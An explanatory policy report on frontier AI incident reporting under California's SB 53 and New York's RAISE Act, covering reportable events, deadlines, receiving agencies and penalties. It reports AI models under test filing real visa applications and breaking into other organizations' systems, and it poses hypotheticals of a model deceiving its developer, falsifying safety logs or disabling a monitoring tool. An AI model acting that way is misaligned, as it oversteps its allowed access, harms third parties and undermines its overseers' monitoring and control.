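# Reporting frontier AI safety incidents to state agencies in California and New York

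## What the two laws require and which events they count

An AI incident report is a notice to a government agency that something has gone seriously wrong with an AI model. California and New York were the first American states to require these reports from developers of the most powerful models. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is generally known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under SB 53, developers must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours to report to an office in its Department of Financial Services (DFS). Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, as LaRoche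 notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026).

The laws impose several duties besides incident reporting. Any developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and periodically send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models. Incident reports cover what has already happened rather than what a developer expects or plans, and the two states define the reportable events in the same terms.

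### What a report is for

Unlike an agency, a developer can see the instructions a model received, the logs of what it did, and the results of unpublished tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it gives government bodies some power to check their claims.

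An episode from 2026 shows how much more an AI developer can know about an incident than the government does. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in May and August, a model being tested at the AI company Anthropic filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and the account of where the applications came from is Anthropic's.

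A reporting duty gives the state some of that knowledge without relying on a company's goodwill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for one in California, drawing on existing systems in aviation, vaccination and cybersecurity. Regulators who gather reports from many companies can notice hazards that nobody listed in advance and warn others who run similar technology. The burden on a company is fairly low, since it has nothing to file until something happens. Bommasani and colleagues also identify weaknesses. Evidence from vaccine reporting suggests that people underreport even when the law requires reports. Agencies also need staff to read and investigate the reports, and handling mandatory cyber-incident reports is estimated to cost the federal cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years.

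Both legislatures wrote this purpose into the opening findings of their laws, but California's wording is slightly broader. The findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, say that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, says only "monitor effectively". The difference may matter little, because findings impose no duties.

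### Why states became the receivers

California's earlier attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, build in a means of shutting it down, submit to outside audits and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, report safety incidents within 72 hours. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not accept a law that lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The message appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, a bill analysis of 16 July 2025.

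He asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to supply something of the kind. Their working group published the California Report on 17 June 2025. The California Report took no position on any bill but set out principles, including a system of adverse-event reporting that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It advised the state to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly inclusive criteria in other systems had made useful reports hard to find among the irrelevant ones. It also advised that agencies review the reports often and revise the criteria, perhaps with authority to widen them.

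SB 53 was then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced on 9 July 2025 that he would turn it into a transparency law along the lines of the group's recommendations. No federal statute covered the same issues, and in his signing statement Newsom defended state action "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The federal government has since taken limited steps. According to Hoefer, a White House task force declared in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a disclosure process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incident response.

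The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing, and it prohibited them from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but an amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that closely follows the text of SB 53, including its definitions.

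### Who must report

Both laws use computing power to define which developers they cover. They define a foundation model as an AI model that has broad training data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an existing model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so the laws can cover a company before it finishes training its first one.

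A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but in both states the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones.

New York's RAISE Act has limits that SB 53 lacks. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

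Because computing thresholds go out of date quickly, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. That list does not include the definition of a reportable incident, although Bommasani and colleagues wanted agencies to keep the criteria for reporting under review. The New York office is less restricted, because its annual report must include any changes to the state's act that it recommends.

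### Which events count

Part of the incident definition rests on another term, catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Scale alone does not suffice, because the model must also have done one of these things:

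- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition would therefore not cover a billion-dollar attack in which a human hacker used a model as an adviser, because a person directed the attack. Both laws also exclude risks from information publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

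Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage. If an incident destroys $10 million of equipment and the owner's shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $10 million counts.

With that term in place, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies out the weights of a frontier model without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Whoever has them can run the model.)
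2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

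Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have happened already. Deception by a model does not, but it must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. If an AI agent working inside its developer's offices falsified the logs that the safety team reads, the developer would have to report it only if the deception met that condition. The developer makes that judgment first, from records that it alone holds. The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to draw out deception, so a model that deceives its developer during an ordinary test of coding skill could still trigger a report.

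The two laws could have defined incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review with case studies from nine safety-critical industries, counts events that "did or could have caused harm" and treats how far a risk must materialize as a choice for the system's designer. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 also covered more events than the final law. Unauthorized access to model weights was reportable even if it harmed no one, loss of control counted if it caused financial loss or property damage, and deception counted without any showing of increased risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in a second analysis titled *SB 53* and dated 11 September, listed the narrowing of these provisions among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Another change broadened the bill by lowering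 the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter retains part of the wider definition and counts a theft of weights that leads only to property loss as a critical safety incident. But the chapter uses the term to determine which employees are responsible for managing such risks and are therefore protected. It does not expand what the company must report.

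The narrow list is defensible, since Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting narrow. But they also wrote that the criteria should be broad enough to catch unforeseen sources of risk, which the definition does poorly. A developer could discover a dangerous new capability, or lose control of a model for a day, without having to report it if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. That is hard to reconcile with findings that present reports as a warning of emerging threats. The problem arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

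### Three invented events

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to report that thieves broke into its servers and copied the weights of its best frontier model if nobody is hurt, even though the thieves can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer would have to report the theft if it later led to a death or injury and the developer found out.

In the second case, a frontier model with no meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack that stops production at several factories. The attack causes $400 million in property damage, and again nobody gets hurt. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list of relevant conduct, but the loss is well short of $1 billion, so on the natural reading this is not reportable either. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because a catastrophic risk is a *risk* of more than $1 billion in damage, and an attack that might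 foreseeably have cost that much was arguably such a risk, even if it materialized only in part. Neither law expressly settles whether the actual harm must reach the threshold. The incident would be reportable if the model had deceived its developer in order to carry out the attack, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a frontier model running machinery in a warehouse stops responding to its operator's commands and one of the machines breaks a worker's arm, the developer must report it in California, and also in New York if the model has the necessary connection to the state. Loss of control has no minimum number of victims and the injury need not be serious, so this accident counts even though $400 million in damage probably does not. Neither law defines "loss of control", so the developer's most likely argument against reporting would be that the accident was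 an ordinary malfunction.

### Timeline to January 2028

- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and requests a report on frontier AI.
- 17 June 2025: the working group publishes the California Report.
- 9 July 2025: Wiener announces the expansion of SB 53.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Hochul signs the first version of the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
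- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendment that rewrites the RAISE Act.
- July 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion takes place.
- 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect. In California, Cal OES's duty to produce an annual summary of incidents begins, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations on definitions are due.
- 1 January 2028: the New York office's duty to produce an annual report begins.

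## California's channel: reports to the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 sets out its reporting procedure in one section of California's Business and Professions Code, 22757.13, and leaves most of the decisions to the developer. The warehouse accident described above, in which a frontier model stops responding to its operator and a machine breaks a worker's arm, can illustrate the process from when the developer first learns of an event to when Cal OES has a report on file.

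### From discovery to filing

Suppose the accident happens on 3 March and the warehouse company tells the developer on 10 March. The developer then decides, without the state's involvement, whether the event is a critical safety incident. It has no duty to tell Cal OES about events it considered and ruled out, so the procedure ends if it concludes that the machine simply malfunctioned.

If the event does qualify, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer to report it within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". The week before the warehouse company called therefore does not count. But the law does not define discovery, and the deadline can depend on the definition. Suppose the developer's engineers first learn from the logs on 24 March that the model had been ignoring commands. The report is due on 25 March if discovery means learning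 of the accident, and on 8 April if it means recognizing a loss of control. A cautious developer would report by 25 March.

SB 53 does not expressly require developers to look for incidents. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to incidents, and they risk a penalty if they do not follow it. Smaller frontier developers need no framework. Some events come to light only because a company searches for them. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that after the Hugging Face intrusion her company had reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic could not have reported these cases before it searched, whether or not they are reportable.

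A developer that learns the incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. It must still file its ordinary report within the usual 15 days. In the warehouse case, the 24-hour deadline would apply if the same model were still running heavy machinery at other sites and might hurt someone there. The rule dates from July 2025, when the reports were still to go to the attorney general. In an analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the attorney general was the right official to respond quickly to an imminent threat.

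The 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. The committee's example, a developer detecting that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon, does not fit the enacted text well. Help with a weapon becomes a critical safety incident only when a catastrophic risk has materialized and caused harm. A developer that learned of the weapon before anyone used it would therefore seem to have no duty under SB 53 to alert anybody, though most companies would surely call the authorities anyway.

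### What the report contains

Cal OES's reporting mechanism must include four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The July 2025 version of the bill included only the first three items. A developer could cover all four in a few sentences for the warehouse accident. It would not have to give the cause, the logs, the number of other customers running the same model, or the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat. Cal OES could probably add questions to its form, since the list is only a minimum, but SB 53 gives it no way to compel answers.

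The second item may prove the most useful to the state. A developer has to explain why it thinks an event meets the definition, so Cal OES could learn over time how companies interpret terms such as "loss of control". But it will see companies' reasoning only for events they report, not for those they decide not to report.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the 15-day deadline. They argued that a developer may not know all the facts by then, and they wanted flexibility for investigations. They are probably right about large incidents. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that outside firms were helping the company go through billions of agent actions connected with the July intrusion, and that its investigation was still open. But a company can write a short and plain statement before it finishes investigating.

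A more serious weakness is that a developer that learns more after its first filing "may file an amended report" but does not have to. If the warehouse model's developer found in May that every copy of the model had the same fault, it could leave its March report unchanged. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover some reports that a developer knew to be wrong. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and an early report that later turns out to be incomplete would usually meet that test.

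### The portal and the people who can use it

Developers file through an online portal that Cal OES runs under its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. A September 2025 Senate floor analysis describes the center as the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. The portal accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of risk from internal use, according to its public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page repeats some of the law's findings and links to the full bill, but it has no examples of reportable events and no guidance on when an incident counts as discovered.

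A cybersecurity center is a natural place to report stolen model weights or an autonomous cyberattack. It would presumably have to find expertise elsewhere to handle reports of an industrial injury or a model's help with a pathogen.

Members of the public may also file reports. The injured warehouse worker could give the date and describe what happened, but he would struggle to explain why the event qualifies, because he would have to know that the software ran on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that someone had lost control of it. Cal OES must review every report that a developer submits. It may review reports from the public but does not have to, so it could leave the worker's report unread. SB 53 sets no deadline for a review and does not define what a review involves.

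An employee of the developer could also use the portal, but the law's whistleblower chapter does not list Cal OES among the recipients of protected disclosures. It lists the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who reported to Cal OES would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower statute, and would therefore have good reason to go to the attorney general instead.

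SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. Guru told the August hearing that one of the models involved in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lowered.

After reviewing a report, Cal OES may share it with other parts of government and must draw on it for the annual summary. The report itself is exempt from public-records requests.

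### Internal-use risk summaries

The portal's second kind of submission, required only of large frontier developers, is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use means a developer's own use of its models, for example to write code or run experiments, and it often begins months before the public can use the model. Developers must send these summaries to Cal OES every three months by default, but they can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the agency in writing and do not need its approval.

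The state may well learn more from these summaries than from incident reports, because the summaries arrive whether or not anything has gone wrong. Suppose a developer has an unreleased model work on its own software for four months, and during that time the model disables a monitoring tool. Nobody is hurt, and the developer judges that catastrophe has not become materially more likely, so it has no incident to report. But its framework must address the risk of models circumventing oversight when it uses them internally, so a serious assessment would discuss the episode, and a summary of that assessment should reach Cal OES within a few months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a similar reason for the requirement in its second analysis of the bill, in September 2025. It said that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while transparency reports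 cover only models that a developer has released.

SB 53 does not prescribe the contents or length of a summary, so how much Cal OES learns depends on how much the developer writes. The law also refers to "any assessment" but does not specify what a developer must send if it has made none. The framework requirement partly addresses this, since a large developer must describe how it assesses these risks and then comply with its own description.

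The rules for the state's handling of the risk summaries are even looser. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the documents from intruders. But its duty to review submissions covers only incident reports, as does the annual summary, and the clause that lets Cal OES pass on incident reports does not mention the risk summaries. SB 53 gives officials no instructions for responding to an alarming risk summary.

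The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments on their websites, with redactions where necessary. By September, the bill required a confidential summary instead. The three trade groups still objected, calling a quarterly report unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the documents from Cal OES. The concern about theft is reasonable, because the leading developers' own accounts of where their models are dangerous would be valuable to an attacker, especially when collected in one place. But it is a better argument for strong security at Cal OES than for leaving the state uninformed.

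### Powers and penalties

SB 53 requires Cal OES to set up the two reporting mechanisms, protect the summaries, review developers' incident reports and produce the annual summary. Cal OES may also pass incident reports on. It can make rules only to designate federal reporting requirements that a developer can follow instead of California's.

That leaves out most of what an investigator would want. If the warehouse report reached Cal OES and an analyst wanted the model's logs, the analyst could ask for them and the developer could refuse. SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to:

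- demand documents or answers;
- inspect premises or test a model;
- order a developer to fix a fault;
- write general rules, for instance to define "discovering" or "loss of control".

The law also does not require a developer to preserve evidence of an incident. Its only record-keeping rule applies to published documents and requires a developer that redacts them to keep the unredacted information for five years.

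Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. In the July version, the attorney general would also have received the reports. Under the final law, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot penalize anyone, and the attorney general does not receive them directly. SB 53 gives the attorney general no new investigative powers, so any power to compel documents before a lawsuit would have to come from other law.

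Separating reporting from enforcement probably has only a small benefit here. A developer might write more frankly to an agency that cannot fine it, but Cal OES can forward the report to other state agencies, and SB 53 gives the developer no immunity for what it admits.

The penalty clause, section 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that had trained a frontier model and earned $300 million last year would have to report the warehouse accident within 15 days, but SB 53 sets no penalty for not reporting it. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would become a large frontier developer, and subject to penalties, only in January 2027.

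A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the largest companies. The same maximum applies to a large developer that fails to send an internal-use risk summary, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. A company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

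In July 2025, Senator Wiener agreed to three tiers of penalties, based on whether a violation was knowing and whether it endangered people. Minor violators would have had 30 days to correct the problem before paying anything. The bill's maximum penalty was at one stage $10 million. The September amendments cut that to $1 million and dropped the tiers and the grace period. The trade groups had wanted 60 days to correct violations, and they complained that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

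### How the reportable events narrowed

The list of reportable events was expanded before it was shortened. On 16 July 2025, the committee's analysis described amendments that Wiener had accepted, including one that added a fifth kind of critical safety incident. A developer would have had to report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own safety protocol, even if the model had caused no harm and had not misbehaved. One such threshold might be the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

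Floor amendments in the Assembly then changed the bill heavily, and the amended text of 5 September went back to the committee for a second hearing. The committee cautioned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the transcript of the 11 September hearing, records that the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes per witness. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 45 votes to 7.

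| Subject | July 2025, with the accepted amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property loss | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
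| First reaching a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Cyberattacks that can count toward a catastrophic risk | The model conducts or assists in the attack | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Cal OES |

The narrowing was a concession to opponents. The second analysis does not identify which opponents asked for it, but two groups came close to asking in letters described in the July analysis. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies urged Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" from the incident provisions and focus on actual risks and harms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that companies might be investigated for what a model might enable rather than what it had "demonstrably done".

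The Chamber of Commerce coalition, which opposed the bill, had argued that developers cannot reasonably report incidents in products that other companies build on their models, especially when anyone can download and modify a model. The final law has no exemption for such cases, but the reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer discovers the incident, which removes much of the unfairness. As a result, nobody has a duty to report an accident with a downloaded copy if the developer never learns of it.

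Dropping the threshold category probably reduced the number of reports to Cal OES more than any other change. In its July analysis, the committee quoted 2025 statements in which Google and OpenAI said that their models were approaching danger thresholds, so reports of that kind might have begun arriving soon after the law took effect. The state still gets some of this information, because a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk publicly when it releases a model, and confidentially for models in internal use. But neither summary is due within 15 days of the discovery, and a developer that sets a longer schedule for its confidential summaries could take many months.

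A press release from Wiener's office on the California Senate website lists threats from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of what companies must report. It omits the condition that most such events are reportable only if they injure someone or cause a catastrophe.

### Staff, money and compliance

Because the bill moved the reports to Cal OES so late, nobody had estimated what the work would cost the agency. The Senate floor analysis of September 2025 estimated that the Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, but it gave no figure for Cal OES. The Department of Justice estimate still included reviewing critical incident reports, a job the bill had by then given to Cal OES.

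The Governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the incident and summary mechanisms, starting in the 2026–27 budget year, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for a hearing on 5 March. The Department of Justice would get eight positions and about $2.2 million. The subcommittee's staff recommended holding both requests open. California's budget year starts in July, so the Cal OES request did not cover the first six months in which the duty applied.

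Two positions is a very small team for Cal OES, which would have 1,914 in the same budget. For comparison, the Governor asked for three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for pets during evacuations. Two people may be enough to receive a few short reports a year. They would struggle to assess technical summaries from several large developers every quarter while also investigating a serious incident, although the Cybersecurity Integration Center's other staff could presumably help.

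Outsiders can't easily tell how much work Cal OES has had. Neither the portal page nor the March budget agenda gives a count of reports received, and the agency does not have to account for them until its first annual summary. Legislators seem to have been no better informed. At the August 2026 hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had examined the bill twice, said, "Unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

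Her remark is not evidence that any company broke the law, because a developer could have complied without filing an incident report if no event met the definition. The internal-use risk summaries are a better test of compliance, because large developers should have been sending them since early 2026, on whatever schedule each had chosen. Cal OES receives the summaries, so it must know which companies have sent one, but SB 53 does not require it to tell the legislature.

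Bauer-Kahan also said that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about a serious cyberattack. She mistakenly applied the test for a catastrophic risk to loss of control, which is reportable if it injures even one person. But she was largely right about attacks that cause only financial damage, as the example of the stopped factories showed.

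## New York's channel: reports to the Department of Financial Services

New York and California define a critical safety incident in the same words, so developers have to report the same events to both. The states differ in how soon the report is due and what the receiving agency can do with it. Cal OES has almost no power to follow up a report. The office in New York's Department of Financial Services will keep a register of the largest developers, charge them for its costs and write rules. New York's provisions are in sections 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law, as printed in Senate bill S8828.

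### The 72-hour deadline

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The act joins these two triggers with "or" and does not specify which applies if they fall on different days. Presumably the earlier one does, because otherwise a developer could always wait for its own determination, and the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect.

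The belief trigger partly solves a problem in SB 53, which gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident but does not define the word. In New York, a company cannot delay the deadline by leaving the matter with its lawyers for two weeks once the facts point clearly enough to an incident. But the act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, and an engineer might see the decisive log entry days before the legal department does. The belief must also cover every part of the definition of an incident, so a developer that knows its model deceived the safety team could still argue that it had no reason to think a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

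New York's report requires the same four items as California's, which a company can prepare in three days. As in California, amended reports are optional and the same 24-hour rule applies to imminent danger.

Large developers must also send New York their internal-use risk summaries every three months, but here a developer that prefers a different schedule needs the office's agreement. The office can therefore refuse a schedule that would leave a year between summaries.

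Incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law. The exemption for the internal-use summaries seems to contain a drafting error, since it refers to assessments under section 1421 when section 1422 requires them. A court would probably exempt the summaries anyway.

### A stolen model in both states

Suppose a San Francisco developer with $2 billion in annual revenue sells access to a frontier model, and some of its customers are in New York. In March 2027, thieves copy the model's weights and use the copy to attack a chemical plant in Ohio.

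| Date | Event | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Thieves copy the weights | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| Thursday 4 March | The developer detects the theft | Nothing due, since nobody is hurt | Nothing due, since nobody is hurt |
| Wednesday 10 March | The thieves' copy tampers with the plant's controls, and a technician suffers burns | An incident has occurred, but the developer does not know | The same |
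| Monday 15 March, 9 a.m. | The plant's security consultants tell the developer that the attack code resembles its model's output | The 72 hours may have started | The 15 days may have started |
| Tuesday 16 March, 3 p.m. | The consultants send a file that matches the stolen weights, logs of the attack, and login details for a second plant | The 72 hours have started | The 15 days have started, on the natural reading |
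| Wednesday 17 March, 3 p.m. | | 24-hour warning due | 24-hour warning due |
| Friday 19 March, 3 p.m. | | Report due | |
| Monday 22 March | The developer's review committee formally concludes that an incident occurred | No effect | The 15 days start only now, on the developer's most favorable reading |
| Wednesday 31 March | | | Report due |

The hardest day to classify is 15 March. Many models write similar code, and an ordinary paying customer could have produced the attack without the stolen copy, but the developer has known about the theft for 11 days. If the resemblance is enough for a reasonable belief, the New York report is due at 9 a.m. on 18 March. A cautious company would file by then, and the act does not penalize a report that proves unnecessary.

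The login details found on 16 March suggest that the thieves may attack again and hurt someone, so the 24-hour rule applies. One call to the FBI would probably satisfy both states' versions of the rule, but the developer would still have to file its ordinary reports.

New York gets its report 12 days before California's deadline, but filing in New York does not satisfy SB 53. The developer has a legal reason to send the same four items to Cal OES at once, because its New York report would be strong evidence that it had discovered the incident by 19 March. That would make it hard to argue that California's 15 days began on 22 March. The law firm Kilpatrick predicted in *From Transparency to Oversight* that companies might design their incident procedures around New York's deadline. If they do, California will get faster reports without changing its law.

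Neither state would hear of the theft between 4 and 10 March, when a warning might still have protected the plant.

The plant's location doesn't affect whether New York's act applies. The act requires only some connection between the model and the state, and having customers there is enough, because deploying a model means making it available to a third party. If the thieves had taken an unreleased model that the developer ran only in California, the act would apply only if the model was operating in New York in some other way, perhaps because the thieves ran their copy on a server there.

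### Registration and fees

From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the office's costs paid. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. It must give:

- its legal identity and every name it does business under;
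- the addresses of its head office and its New York offices;
- its major owners;
- three contact people.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company needs to list only owners of 50 percent or more, and many have no such owner.

The contacts matter most for incident reporting because the act makes them responsible for receiving inquiries from the office and other government bodies. If news broke of an accident with a registered developer's model, officials would know whom to call even before a report arrived. The office must also publish a list of registered developers, without the contact details. SB 53 has no register, so Californians have to work out for themselves which companies it covers.

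Unlike a license, registration requires no approval, and the act gives no grounds for refusing or revoking it. The office therefore cannot bar a developer from operating in New York for being too careless, though it can require more information on the registration form.

The fees cover all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The department divides them among large developers "in pro rata shares", but the act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the office cost $6 million a year and eight companies registered, equal shares would be $750,000 each, while shares based on revenue would leave the two or three biggest companies paying most of the total. Either way, the office's funding does not depend on a budget request like the one California's Governor had to make for Cal OES.

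A developer that fails to register, or does not correct false information in its disclosure statement, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can impose this itself after notice and a hearing, and can also collect any unpaid fees. The penalty for a full year without registration would be $365,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general might be able to seek more, since the statement is arguably a document that the act's main penalty clause requires developers to transmit.

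### Penalties

That main clause lets the attorney general sue large frontier developers for the same violations as in California, including failing to report an incident. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If the developer in the example reported to neither state, it could face a total of $2 million in penalties for the missing reports. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York act, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws.

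Smaller frontier developers, which face no penalty for failing to report, don't register either, so the office may not know that they exist.

The higher maximum of $3 million for repeat violations is not much of a deterrent by itself, since it is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold. The act also does not define what counts as a later violation, so a developer that missed two reports in one week could argue that both were part of its first violation.

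### Rules the office can write

The office's power to make rules may prove more important than the shorter deadline. The office can adopt the rules it needs to implement the act, and it may also consider new reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act gives "post-critical safety incident information" as an example.

In the chemical plant case, the report due on 19 March could omit how the thieves got in, what the developer had done to secure its other models, and whether more copies of the weights were in circulation. A rule could require the developer to answer such questions within, say, 30 days. This would do much to fix a weakness in both states' systems, which make amendments optional. Other rules could define "loss of control" or specify whose knowledge starts the 72-hour period.

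It is less clear whether the office could require reports of events outside the statutory definition, such as a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. The phrase "additional reporting" is broad enough to include them. But the legislature replaced a broad definition with a narrow one, and a developer would argue that the office cannot restore by rule what lawmakers took out. The legislature also chose cautious wording, writing that the office "may consider" new requirements rather than that it may impose them.

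The act gives the office no express power to subpoena records, inspect premises or order a developer to fix a model. If DFS has such powers over AI developers, they come from other statutes.

As of early December 2026, DFS does not appear to have proposed any rules under the act. Unless it acts quickly, developers will have only the statute to guide them on 1 January.

### From the June 2025 bill to the final law

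The legislature passed a rather different act in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), bill S6953B, used the term "safety incident". It covered any known case of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage caused in specified ways. It also covered four kinds of lesser event, if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of such harm:

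- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- theft, leak or escape of model weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model.

None of those four required an injury. Under that bill, the developer in the example would probably have had to report the theft by 7 March, three days before the attack on the plant, because a catastrophe is more likely when criminals have a dangerous model.

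| Subject | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers |
| Events short of a catastrophe | Reportable if they demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if someone is injured, or if deception by the model demonstrates a materially increased risk |
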